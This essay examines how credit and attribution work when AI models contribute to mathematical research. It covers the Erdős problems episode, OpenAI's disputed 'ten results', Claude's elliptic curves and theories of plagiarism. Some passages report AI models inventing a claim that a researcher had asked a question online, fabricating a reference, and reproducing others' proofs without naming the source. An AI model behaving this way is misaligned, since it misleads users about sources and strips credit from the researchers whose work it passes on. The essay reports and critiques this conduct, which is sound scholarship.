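Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, also regards AI as a tool. When judging a paper as a human contribution, he would subtract everything that "standard AI tools can reproduce", even if the author did it by hand. That leaves the choice of problem, a decisive observation or reformulation, new concepts, the organisation of a theory, and responsibility for the mathematics. He compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries passengers a long way but doesn't choose their destination.

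Guo applies the same baseline to every paper because nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether an author used a model. The advantage is that an author gains nothing by hiding a model's lemma, since the lemma would have counted for nothing anyway. Most other versions of the tool view leave authors tempted to hide a model's contribution.

The word "reproduce" is hard to apply. What models can do changes from month to month, so the baseline needs a date. It also depends on the prompt. In Vassilevska Williams's experiment, two public models succeeded only when they had her student's notes, which already set out the approach. Whether standard tools could reproduce the 3SUM algorithm therefore depends on whether the notes count as part of the tool or part of the human contribution. Once a paper is public, a model's answer may come from the paper itself. Huiberts similarly argues in *AI-assisted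 Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that some questions about what a model could do become unanswerable after publication, because later models absorb the paper. A referee who wanted to apply Guo's rule strictly would have to run the experiment before publication.

To support his description of AI as "a tool, not a mathematical person", Guo cites studies in which weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting persistent blind spots. These studies are good evidence that high performance doesn't guarantee robust understanding, but they matter less for credit. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem needed to know what the computer had done, even though it understood nothing about maps.

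Subtraction also measures only how much credit the author should keep. It doesn't identify where the subtracted part came from, so a trick that earns the author no credit may still need a citation to Smith. Guo does ask authors to disclose substantive use of a model by stating what they used it for, usually without naming the product.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Some that look open have already been solved. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent time on one before discovering that somebody had solved it in 1976, in a paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which doesn't indicate which problem it solves.

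Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that Sawhney was looking through the site one evening in October 2025 and thought Problem 339 seemed too straightforward to be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Erdős had posed the problem with Ronald Graham in a 100-page paper that roughly 700 others cite, so finding the solution by hand would have taken a very long time. Bubeck and colleagues, including Sawhney, report that the first query, with only a screenshot of the problem's page, was enough. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem the site listed as open, and found published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten others.

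OpenAI's researchers at first described the model's ability accurately. *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (eWeek, 2025) traces the story to a 12 October post in which Bubeck called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman" at searching the literature. Within about a week, Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". His post is no longer online, but Olson (2025) quotes it in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

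Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper solving the problem. Futurism's *Do the Math* also quotes him as saying there was "no need to describe it as something it's not!" TechCrunch (2025) reported that Bubeck then conceded that "only solutions in the literature were found" but maintained that this was an achievement, because he knew how hard such searches are.

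Part of the trouble was the phrase "found solutions", which The Decoder criticised as ambiguous. It can mean working out solutions or coming across them in a journal. Weil's use of "previously unsolved" made the first meaning seem more likely. Most worries about credit concern humans taking credit for a model's work, but here a company credited its model with work that mathematicians had done, in some cases decades earlier. If Weil had treated GPT-5 as a search engine, he would have named those mathematicians.

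In November, Bubeck and colleagues classified this work as "Deep literature search", but wrote that some of it went "far beyond the functionality of a search engine". Their examples partly support this. Erdős's Problem 515 asks whether, for any entire function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. GPT-5 found a 1984 paper about integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic. A function is subharmonic if its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average on the circle. Since |f|^(−λ) = e^(−λ log|f|), and log|f| is subharmonic, the paper's result answers Erdős's question. But the paper never mentions Erdős or his problem, and somebody searching for his integral would probably have missed it.

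GPT-5 also added a step for a weaker version of Problem 750. The weaker version is to find a graph with infinite chromatic number in which every set of m vertices contains at least (½ − ε)m that have no edges between them. A 1982 paper had constructed graphs with infinite chromatic number in which any m vertices include at least (1 − ε)m that can be split into two sets, with no edges inside either. The added step was that the larger set has at least (1 − ε)m/2 vertices, which is enough. The deduction is easy, and nobody would dispute the credit for it, but it wasn't in the paper the model found.

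In the same project, GPT-5 contributed a new idea towards Problem 848. That idea, together with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site, allowed Sawhney and Sellke to settle the problem. The same two people had therefore used one model as a search tool for some problems and as a source of new ideas for another. Similarly, Howlett reported in February 2026 that AI had helped to change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly through literature search, but that in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. Whether a model is a tool therefore depends on what it contributed in each case, and knowing which model an author used isn't enough to decide.

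### The comparison in the four cases

The analogy fits well when a model names an existing paper. Thomas Bitoun, one of the mathematicians interviewed in *The Social Proof*, was looking for the source of a conjectural statement attributed to Jean-Pierre Serre. Experts couldn't help him, but Google's Gemini gave him a correct reference. If he uses it, he should cite the source, and his readers lose little if he never mentions Gemini. Gemini also invented a reference in the same answer, so he had to check what it gave him, but careful authors read what they cite anyway.

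Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that it is "a mistake to say it's 'just a search engine'". His example was that a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. But a search engine could have done the same if he had known what to type. With the model, he could describe his difficulty instead, which makes it a much better search engine but not a co-author.

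The comparison with a search engine fails when a model reproduces a paper's result without naming the paper, because a search engine links to its sources. Bubeck and colleagues recount how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 for the least number of parity checks needed by a type of error-correcting code linked to graphs on n vertices. After several false arguments, and an invented claim that one of them had already asked the question online, the model gave an elegant proof that the answer is at least ⌊n/2⌋ (n/2 rounded down). They then found a matching construction themselves and were very excited. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same bound nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his.

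When the two researchers later queried GPT-5 Pro again, it gave Alon's theorem with its number. By then they knew of his paper, and they asked whether the model knew anything about the question, which is closer to a literature search than to a request for a proof. One attempt doesn't show that the wording made the difference, but it suggests that a model can work as a search engine when used as one. Google shows where each result came from, but a model may have to be asked, so Etingof recommends always asking it to list its sources, checking them independently, and requesting the most closely related literature more than once.

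The new trick also strains the comparison, because there was nothing to find. GPT-5 Pro's bound of 1.5/L fell between the bounds in the two published versions of the gradient descent paper. Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web, and its proof differed from the one in the second version. After the Erdős project, Bloom, Tao and others began posting reports that GPT-5 and other models could not find a solution to a given problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature doesn't contain one. If a model can't find a proof and then writes one, the proof is hard to describe as a search result.

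People still thank a student who finds an argument by trying one trick after another until something works. So saying that a model searched a space of possible arguments, rather than a library, isn't enough to show that it needs no thanks.

A whole proof raises the same problem on a larger scale. The 3SUM algorithm is a useful test because its main ingredients were already in print. Alman and Vassilevska Williams trace it to a 1982 matrix multiplication method by Don Coppersmith, which rests on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The task is to compute only N²/√D of the N² entries in the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. Computing these entries one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing all N² entries takes slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm runs Coppersmith's method but skips the operations that affect only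 unwanted entries, which for small enough D reduces the number of steps to about N²/D^0.063. Published reductions then extend the speedup to 3SUM and shortest paths.

A search engine could have returned Coppersmith's paper, Schönhage's identity and the reductions, but not the observation that so few operations remain once one skips the rest, because nobody had made it. Similarly, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the approach in the unit distance proof as one that no human had ever attempted, although it used existing tools and was straightforward in hindsight. A defender of the tool view can fairly say that human work supplied all the parts, but that is also true of most human proofs, and we still credit the person who put the parts together.

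Alman and Vassilevska Williams also report that Claude verified their main results in Lean. In that task, Claude checked an argument by rules that people had fixed in advance, as Appel and Haken's computer had done. They credit Claude in the same abstract with both a discovery and a tool's work, and would have badly misled readers if they had mentioned only the verification.

### Papers mention tools too

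Even when a model is a tool, an author may have to mention it. Mathematicians don't cite Google, but they often cite other software. The developers of Magma, a computer algebra system, ask users to cite a 1997 paper by Wieb Bosma, John Cannon and Catherine Playoust, and thousands of authors have done so. Readers can then see what produced a computation and how they might repeat it, and they don't take the citation to mean that Magma was a collaborator.

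Huiberts argues that treating a model as an instrument is a reason to report more about how it was used. Mathematicians never needed a methods section, she writes, because they all used the same methods: reading the literature, going for walks, talking at a whiteboard and taking long showers. A model is a new method, and she writes that "you cannot learn about the planets without learning about your telescope". Researchers in computational fields already report how they used their machines. She finds a bare statement that a model proved three lemmas far too little, because it assigns credit without describing what anyone did. Guo would ask for less, and would normally leave out the product's name, but he also wants readers to know what the tool did.

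## When a model passes on another researcher's idea without naming the source

An author who reports in a methods section that a model proved three lemmas can't add that one of them came from somebody else's paper if the model didn't name the source and the author doesn't know it. Even a very careful account of how the author used ChatGPT gives no credit to the hypothetical Smith, whose 1975 idea reached the author through the model. Three recent works consider the problem from Smith's position. They agree that she loses something but disagree about who is to blame.

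### Who wronged Smith?

Earp and colleagues call the case a "perpetratorless crime". They borrow from the philosopher Miranda Fricker the idea that people can suffer an injustice as knowers, and they think Smith suffers one when others use her insight and nobody recognises it as hers, whatever anyone intended. The user couldn't cite a paper she had never heard of, so she has not plagiarised in the conventional sense, and it makes no sense to blame the model. This leaves a "responsibility gap", Matthias's (2004) term for harms that no agent can fairly answer for. Earp and colleagues allow that a user who knows the risk may be partly responsible for choosing to use a model.

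Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, calls this "automated plagiarism" in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026). He defines it as "misattribution that is intrinsic to the generation process" and not the result of any researcher's intent. In his view, reproducing someone's work without attribution is enough to count as plagiarism. An American university could accept that description and still find no misconduct, because US rules also require at least recklessness.

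Hosseini and Resnik's 2026 commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence puts the responsibility on the user. According to Northwestern University, where Hosseini works, he argues that people who skip their own background research and don't review the output carefully may not notice that the tool has plagiarised. He and Resnik propose changing the misconduct rules to make clear that avoiding this is the user's job. The penalties for misconduct include retraction, loss of grants and dismissal, so it matters how much checking is enough. A researcher who pastes in a lemma without looking anything up has clearly checked too little. One who searches for two days and misses an old paper because it uses different terminology has done roughly what Hosseini asks, but the paper still goes uncited, so blaming the user only partly closes the responsibility gap.

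### "I could not find it"

Mossel also describes how the source gets lost. He observes that models usually avoid claiming a discovery. When a user asks whether a result is known, the model reports that it searched and found nothing, and the user then declares the result new. The misattribution is "laundered through the user". This can happen without a lie at either step, because the search may have found nothing and the user may have believed that this settled the matter.

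The "soft certificate" of Bubeck and colleagues rests on the same kind of failed search. How much such a certificate is worth depends on how often the model finds a source that does exist. Suppose the user thinks there is a probability p that someone has already published the idea, and the model finds a published source with probability q. After a failed search, the probability that a source exists anyway is

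p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If p is one half and the model finds nine sources out of ten, this comes to about 9%. If it finds only three out of ten, it comes to about 41%. These illustrative numbers show why the certificate works better for some questions than for others. An Erdős problem is easier to search for because it has a number, a standard statement and a community that writes about it. A lemma in the middle of a proof often has no name to search for, and searches tend to miss obscure papers like Smith's.

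The wording of the question may matter too, since GPT-5 Pro named Noga Alon's theorem once Guruswami and Gopalan asked what it knew about their problem. Mossel advises users to check the literature carefully before they claim a model's answer as their own.

### Whether models only retrieve

Mossel presents reasoning and plagiarism as rival explanations of what models do. On his account, the same lemma is evidence for one or the other depending on whether someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and since developers keep that data private, nobody can settle the question. He doesn't claim to have shown that models never reason, but he offers several examples of machine discoveries that looked less impressive on inspection:

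- In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found new algorithms for matrix multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer later showed that standard combinatorial search could find some of them.
- In 2023, the developers of a system called GNoME announced 2.2 million new crystal structures. Cheetham and Seshadri found that many were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.
- Language models scored well on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they changed the names or numbers.

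This evidence is out of date, and some of it was never relevant. AlphaTensor and GNoME are not language models. If ordinary search methods can find AlphaTensor's algorithms, the algorithms are less remarkable, but that doesn't suggest AlphaTensor copied them. The GSM8K result concerned older language models doing school arithmetic. More recent results show that models do produce new mathematics. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that models, with varying levels of autonomy, had solved over half the problems in First Proof, a set of research questions whose organisers had held back their own solutions. Later that year, Claude found the 3SUM algorithm.

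Smith's complaint still holds, because being able to reason doesn't give a model a record of its sources. A model can derive nine steps of a proof and recall the tenth from somebody's paper, so the same proof can contain both reasoning and plagiarism. Readers may see no difference between the derived steps and the recalled one.

### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Humans prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI originally described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

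Within a week, specialists objected. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The two complaints differ considerably, both in the mathematics and in what OpenAI cited.

#### Sphere packing

The sphere-packing problem asks how much of a space equal balls can fill. In high dimensions nobody knows the answer, but mathematicians can prove upper limits. Dmitry Gorbachev, and independently Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, developed one method for doing this, which uses a function f. The function is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, is never negative.

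Suppose a packing repeats itself in cells of volume V, with N centres in each cell and every two centres at least 1 apart. Add up the values of f at all the differences between centres, counting from the N centres of one cell. Different centres are at least 1 apart, so they contribute nothing positive, and the total is at most N·f(0). A classical identity called Poisson summation turns the same total into a sum of values of f̂, none of them negative, so it is also at least N²·f̂(0)/V. Putting these together gives

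N/V ≤ f(0) / f̂(0)

so any suitable f limits how densely anyone can pack the balls. The hard part is finding the best f. In the paper behind the announcement, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, the model determined how good this method can get in high dimensions. The resulting limit on the density in d dimensions shrinks like 2^(−0.6044d). The previous record, from 1978, was about 2^(−0.5991d). In 1,000 dimensions, the change in the exponent alone is worth a factor of about 40.

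The difficulty is that the conditions on f and f̂ constrain two functions at once. The proof deals with this by using the Mellin transform, which describes how a function behaves when one rescales distances. If X_f(t) is the Mellin transform of f along a suitable line, then

X_f̂(t) = m(t) · X_f(−t)

where m(t) is an explicit factor of absolute value 1. Taking the Fourier transform now amounts to changing the sign of t and multiplying by something known. The proof relies on this identity both to show that no f can beat the new limit and to construct functions that reach it.

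Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised the step because he and Cohn had already applied the Mellin transform to these functions in Section 5 of a 2016 paper, as he pointed out in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026). He felt that OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a companion document that a model wrote from the original chains of thought, presented the step as the first new idea of the proof. He also thought that the document should have emphasised the work of Cohn and his collaborators earlier.

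Miller did not dispute the main theorem and said it had deeply impressed him. He compared the situation to an academic proving something stunning but plagiarising less critical details. Scientific American went further and wrote that the proof "hinges" on Miller's argument.

The reference list for the sphere-packing chapter supports Miller on the citation. The 1 August version has 24 entries, including eight with Cohn as an author and two with Miller, but the 2016 paper isn't among them. OpenAI described the Mellin identity as standard and cited a 1971 textbook and an online handbook of mathematical functions for it. It didn't claim the identity as a discovery in the paper, but it left out the people who had first used it on this kind of function. The credit owed to them is modest compared with the theorem, but OpenAI could have given it in one sentence.

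The 2016 paper was also easy to find. Miller reports that it was the first Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform". An hour later, OpenAI's posting ranked above it. What happens to Smith in Earp and colleagues' example is hypothetical, but here a paper that left out a source did push that source down the search results.

Miller is less convincing on how the idea got there. He is certain that OpenAI trained its models on his paper, and asks what else could explain the similarity. But the identity is in textbooks and suits functions that depend only on distance, so a strong model might well have produced it without his paper. He wrote that the citation was missing either because OpenAI was careless or because its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the sources, and that he would like to believe the second explanation. But he told Scientific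 American that the conduct was deliberate and systematic and pointed to research misconduct. By his own account, he had stopped looking after the second page, which was enough to find a missing citation but not to show that the conduct was systematic.

It is also not entirely clear what OpenAI's paper now cites. In September, flyingpenguin's blog post *ThanksNOTgiving* reported that it cites the 2016 paper for a preliminary step. The 1 August version doesn't include that citation, so OpenAI probably added it later. If so, Miller and Cohn are now cited, but not for the idea that the complaint was about.

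#### The non-sofic group

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the symmetries of an object. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table, with errors at only a tiny proportion of the points. The permutation representing an operation must also move nearly every point, unless the operation does nothing. In 2000, Benjamin Weiss asked whether a non-sofic group exists, and OpenAI's model has since constructed one.

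The proof assumes that the group is sofic and derives a contradiction. Linking each point of the finite set to the points where the permutations send it gives a network. In 2016, Gábor Kun proved that if the group has a rigidity property called property (T), one can split this network into separate expanders by changing a negligible share of the links. An expander is a network so well connected that removing a few links cannot cut off a large part of it.

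In 2019, Kun and Andreas Thom studied two groups, K and J, whose operations commute with each other, where K has property (T). They proved that if the network for K is a single expander, every finite part of J's multiplication table fits exactly inside some finite group. Their result requires just one expander, but Kun's theorem may give a huge number of them.

Astra filled that gap by finding a larger group that contains K and J, with an operation that moves copies of both inside K. This extra structure forces the expanders to match up in size, so J leaves nearly all of them in place. One can then consider just one expander and apply the theorem of Kun and Thom. For J the model used Thompson's group V, which gives the contradiction because it has finite parts that do not fit inside any finite group.

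OpenAI did credit Kun and Thom in the paper. It named both theorems in the chapter's abstract and explained in the introduction what each one provides and why neither is enough alone. The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics, where Kun works, says that the proof "relies crucially" on his results, and the abstract supports this. Thom called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". He has separately asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations fed into the result, as Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports.

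The objection here was to OpenAI's announcement. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and he blamed a "big PR machine" for the rest. He argued that the papers of 2016 and 2019 showed humans had not been stuck. OpenAI's sentence was narrowly defensible, since it referred to progress on "the main result" and nobody had yet produced a non-sofic group. But few readers would have guessed from it that two of the theorems the proof relied on were at most ten years old.

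#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the claim about the decade. The announcement now describes each result as one that "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". According to flyingpenguin, the page kept its original date and has no note about the change.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper that week, "consistent with standard academic practice". This is partly fair, because mathematicians routinely add missing references to their preprints, usually after an email from someone who thinks they should have been cited. But Miller wrote that he could find no contact address for the work, and he had still received no reply on 16 August. Correctness is also separate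 from attribution, and a Lean certificate contains no information about whose ideas a proof uses. When OpenAI discussed credit in its announcement, it mainly considered whether its staff or the model should get it.

Another of the ten proofs, about games in which the players share quantum entanglement, shows how much tracing a source depends on the writing. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that the proof dwells on routine set-up and then introduces the crucial step, deep in the text, as if it were obvious. He said he would love to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar. Mathematicians have usually traced ideas by asking around, but this works badly if the new step is hard to find.

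### Claude's elliptic curves

Anthropic's model drew a similar complaint in October 2026. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists look for curves with many independent solutions in fractions. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun have found some of the curves with the most such solutions.

theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo under the words "Credit where it's due, please". In a video, Lozano-Robledo had called it unfortunate that somebody else had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" before people learned that they exploited the work of Elkies and of Elkies and Klagsbrun.

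He complained that readers had to learn from a third party that the work relied on Elkies and Klagsbrun's methods. He didn't object to the use of those methods, which were published so that others could use them. If he is right, whoever released the curves did not explain how they depended on earlier work. The complaint doesn't show more than that, because theHigherGeometer quotes nothing from the original release, which could, for instance, have named Elkies and Klagsbrun as the previous record holders without crediting their method.

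The source of an example is harder to trace than the source of a proof. Anyone can check that a point lies on a curve by putting its coordinates into the equation, without knowing how someone found the curve. A proof has to show its steps, so an expert like Miller may recognise one of them.

### People forget their sources too

Human researchers also pass on ideas without naming the source, and few people would call it a scandal. Earp et al. give the example of a senior colleague who read Smith's paper decades ago and has forgotten it, though it still shapes his advice. You get the idea from his advice and publish it. You may thank him generously, but Smith gets no credit. They call this human-mediated cryptomnesia. Cryptomnesia means mistaking a forgotten memory for a new idea.

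They see two differences between the colleague and a model. First, the colleague can bear some of the blame, though that probably doesn't help Smith much. The second and more important difference is scale. A forgetful professor affects a handful of papers, but a popular model can give the same trick to thousands of people, and once a few of them have published it, later authors will cite them. A model's omission is also less excusable, because many models can search the literature in minutes, while the professor can't reread everything he has ever read. Miller's title makes this point.

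Citations normally go back only one step. An author who uses the theorem of Kun and Thom cites Kun and Thom, not everyone whose work those two relied on. This works only because the cited paper has its own bibliography, so a reader can go from a textbook to an article, and from there to Smith. An author who names only a model as the source of a trick is also citing one step back, but the model's answer may have no bibliography, in which case readers can't use it to trace the trick to Smith or to find García's objection and Müller's repair.

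The sphere-packing paper omits a researcher's contribution in a different way. OpenAI cited the textbook behind the Mellin identity but not the paper that had already applied it to this problem. A reader who followed the references would have found the general theory but missed its closest application.

### Rederivation or repetition

The model may have produced the idea independently of Smith's work. The author should still cite her, but anyone who accuses the author or the developer of taking her idea needs to know whether the model got it from her work, and several kinds of evidence could help establish that.

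Dates are the simplest evidence. If Smith's paper appeared after the developer had finished collecting training data, and the model had no access to the web or to her drafts, the model can't have got the idea from her. First Proof relied on much the same logic, since its organisers had published no solutions to copy. An earlier date, like that of Miller and Cohn's paper, shows only that the model could have seen the paper.

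People who solve the same problem independently often use the same method, so a shared method is weak evidence of copying. A shared mistake, odd choice of notation or unnecessary assumption is stronger evidence. García found a subtle error in Smith's paper. If a model gave a user Smith's argument with the same error in the same place, it would be hard to believe that the model had produced the argument independently. GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's, which is some evidence of copying, but a short and elegant proof leaves little room for variation. Somebody apparently worked back from the elliptic curves to the methods of Elkies and Klagsbrun, so the curves must have carried some trace of those methods.

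Mossel wants developers and researchers to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the full transcript whenever they attribute a discovery to an AI. The transcript is the easiest to provide. It can show that the user supplied the idea in an uploaded draft, or that the model found it in a web search. It may also record failed attempts. According to OpenAI's companion document, the model first tried to prove the sphere-packing limit with a cruder estimate. That estimate could only rule out radii up to √d/(2√π), and the proof needed √d/π, so the model looked for a different approach and arrived at the Mellin transform. This is good evidence that the model did a lot of work, but it doesn't show why the Mellin transform came up, because a recalled idea can appear in a chain of thought without any label, just like a new one. The document is also a weaker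 source than the original record because a model reconstructed it afterwards.

Even reconstructions of a model's work are scarce. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 more results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only ten came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. For the other 362, outsiders can study the proof but not how the model reached it.

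Mossel considers the training data the most important of the four, and notes that none of the major commercial models makes it public. IBM's Granite models are an exception. If the data were searchable, anyone could check whether it included Smith's paper, though it might also contain the same idea in another language or in different terms. Finding the paper would not show that it had influenced the answer.

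To show that, one would have to test a model that had never seen the paper. A developer could train two models on the same data, except that one never sees Smith's paper or anything based on it, and then give both the same problem many times. If they find the trick equally often, the model didn't need Smith's paper. This would be close to a direct test, but nobody is likely to retrain a frontier model over one disputed lemma. Mossel suggests a cheaper test, comparing how well models answer questions with old answers and questions with new ones. If they do much worse on new ones of similar difficulty, they probably rely heavily on recall. But that would only describe how a model generally works, and could not settle a particular case like Miller's.

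The copying experiments that Mossel cites are mostly about text. Carlini and colleagues used targeted prompts to extract passages of training text verbatim, including rare strings that identified individual people. Mossel expects the same to happen with ideas. He may well be right, but the copying of ideas is much harder to measure, because a program can match two strings of text but it may take a specialist to decide whether two proofs share an idea. He also cites evidence of invented references and adds that even models that retrieve documents don't always connect the right document to the right claim. He leaves it to future research to determine whether recalling an idea without its source is computationally easier than recalling it with its source.

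We also can't tell from the public disputes how often models repeat ideas without credit. Miller noticed the missing citation because a friend showed him the announcement and he knew his own paper well. Kun and Thom work in a small field where colleagues quickly recognised their theorems. Someone who wrote an obscure paper in 1975 may have retired or died, so there may be nobody left to object to a missing citation.

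## Whether leaving out the model is plagiarism, misrepresentation or neither

Sometimes a researcher gets a new trick for her lemma, or a proof of her whole theorem, from a model, and no search finds the idea in earlier work. She checks the argument and publishes it under her own name without mentioning the model. No human author has lost a citation, so if what she did is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason.

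Bouville (2008), in *Plagiarism: Words and ideas*, gives three reasons plagiarism is wrong. It hurts the author whose ideas were taken, deceives readers, and brings the plagiarist undeserved benefits. All three usually apply when the source is a human, so nobody has to decide which matters most, but some apply without the others when the source is a model.

### Taking credit from its owner

Many people think of plagiarism as theft from the original author, who loses citations, recognition and perhaps a promotion. Chapman University's *What's the big deal?*, a page for students, describes using other people's words and ideas without their permission as stealing.

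A researcher who leaves out the model steals from nobody, because the model has no promotion to lose and its developer sold her access so that she could use the answers. She may still have done wrong, because theft doesn't explain ordinary plagiarism very well. Helgesson and Eriksson (2014), in *Plagiarism in research*, point out that you can plagiarise a text that an acquaintance willingly gave you. You can also plagiarise a text of unknown origin from the distant past, when nobody is left to lose anything.

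Medical ghostwriting is a real example of plagiarism with a willing source. A drug company hires a writer to prepare an article, and an academic who did too little to qualify as an author signs it. The writer agrees to this and is paid. In *Profits and Plagiarism* (2010), Tobenna Anekwe nevertheless argues that the practice often involves plagiarism, and that universities and the US government can then treat it as research misconduct. Helgesson and Eriksson agree that it fits their definition of plagiarism, which is using someone else's intellectual product in a way that implies it is one's own.

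A model's position is roughly that of a ghostwriter, but a ghostwriter is clearly "someone else", and it is less clear that a model is. Helgesson and Eriksson considered a broader definition of plagiarism, based on undeserved scientific credit, that would not always require another person's work. They rejected it, partly because it departs from nearly every existing definition. They were thinking of people who republish their own papers, but by the same reasoning, using a model's proof without credit is not plagiarism under their definition unless a model counts as someone.

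Their reason for thinking plagiarism is bad covers more cases than their definition of it does. They think it is bad because it distorts scientific credit, and a paper that hides a model's proof distorts credit too. One of their examples fits this case well. Mr A sees a chair that Ms B designed, builds an identical one and tells his friends that the design is his. He did all the carpentry, but his claim about the design is false. Likewise, a researcher who spends three weeks checking and rewriting a model's proof has earned credit only for the checking and rewriting.

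### Deceiving readers

*It's not stealing* (Maclean's) compares plagiarism to counterfeiting. A forged banknote takes nothing from the government, but money has value only because people presume it is genuine. On this view, the plagiarist's offence is passing the work off as his own, whether or not the source objects or can object. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* applies similar reasoning in law and proposes holding academics who sign ghostwritten articles liable for fraud.

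Bouville adds that a writer can deceive readers only about something in particular. No reader would feel betrayed on learning that a copy-editor had improved an introduction, because nobody reads a paper to learn who edited it. If a paper doesn't disclose that a model produced its proof, the false belief would be that the named author found the argument. Readers will almost certainly believe this about a whole proof. Whether they believe it about a single trick depends on how much help from models they have come to expect.

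He also proposes judging how serious a case is by asking what would have happened if the author had cited properly. If an honest citation would have made the paper unpublishable, the case is clearly plagiarism and clearly wrong. For example, someone who copied an entire article would have to admit that he had done none of the work, and no journal would print it.

The test gives a mixed result for a model's proof. The theorem is still new if the author admits that a model found it, but the author can no longer claim to have discovered it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams credited Claude on their first page, and their paper is no less important for it. But Gowers thought ChatGPT's result on sumsets wasn't worth sending to a journal. Authors with little else to offer therefore have the most to gain from not mentioning the model, and they also mislead their readers most.

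How much the deception matters depends on the reader. *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, imagines a laboratory that solves an open problem with AI and then claims that the AI didn't do much, hoping for more grant money. People who only want to read the proof may not care, but a funder may. The post suggests that the laboratory was foolish to lie, since a team that gets results out of AI could probably get more of them. It also imagines the reverse, in which an AI company hires three mathematicians to solve a problem and deceives investors by telling them that its AI did it.

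Deception about who produced a proof is usually less dangerous than deception about who wrote a drug trial report. A correct theorem is still true if a model's part in proving it is hidden. But an undisclosed writer hired by a drug company may have an interest in making the drug look better than it is, and doctors may act on the report.

### Gaining on rivals

An author who hides that a model produced a lemma may get a job ahead of a rival who disclosed similar help, so the omission can harm the rival.

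The Ethics Centre's *On plagiarism, fairness and AI* finds the complaint about fairness weak, since talent is unfair too. A gifted student may write a better essay in an hour than a struggling one writes in a day, and it would be even stranger to mark the worse essay higher because it took longer. This is a reasonable reply to someone who objects to the use of AI, but it doesn't help an author who hides it. If a committee means to reward a candidate's talent but rewards a hidden model's proof instead, it has made a mistake that the candidate let happen.

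Unfairness can't be the only objection to leaving out the model, because some authors have no rivals. A retired mathematician who hides that her proof came from a model takes nobody's job, yet most colleagues would still think less of her if they found out. Sadler, a philosopher, says plagiarism is wrong because of both "the deception and unfairness", and the two together explain the objection better than either does alone.

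In another example from *Odd Scenarios*, two professors prove a theorem, have their graduate student Carol write it up, and leave their own names off to help her career. They gave up their credit freely, so nobody has stolen it. But readers will think that Carol proved the theorem, and she may beat other students to a job because of it. If deception and unfairness are what matter, this kind gesture is wrong for the same reasons as hiding a model's proof. That conclusion is uncomfortable because the professors mean well, but it is probably correct.

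Leaving out a model that supplied a new trick or a whole proof is misrepresentation if readers would take the paper to mean that the author had the idea. British rules list misrepresentation separately from plagiarism, and the omission is not plagiarism under any definition that requires the source to be another person. The omission is neither when the model's help is so routine that readers already assume it.

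### "I may be overstating myself"

Srikanth Pai (2026), in *Research after AI*, reaches a similar position from his own experience of using Claude and ChatGPT. He is comfortable with software that evaluates an integral or checks a million cases, because he has specified the calculation and usually knows what he has handed over. He is troubled when a model supplies the decisive idea. He accepts journals' instruction that authors take responsibility for the text, but he thinks "responsibility does not settle credit", since being to blame for a wrong proof doesn't mean that the idea behind a correct one was his.

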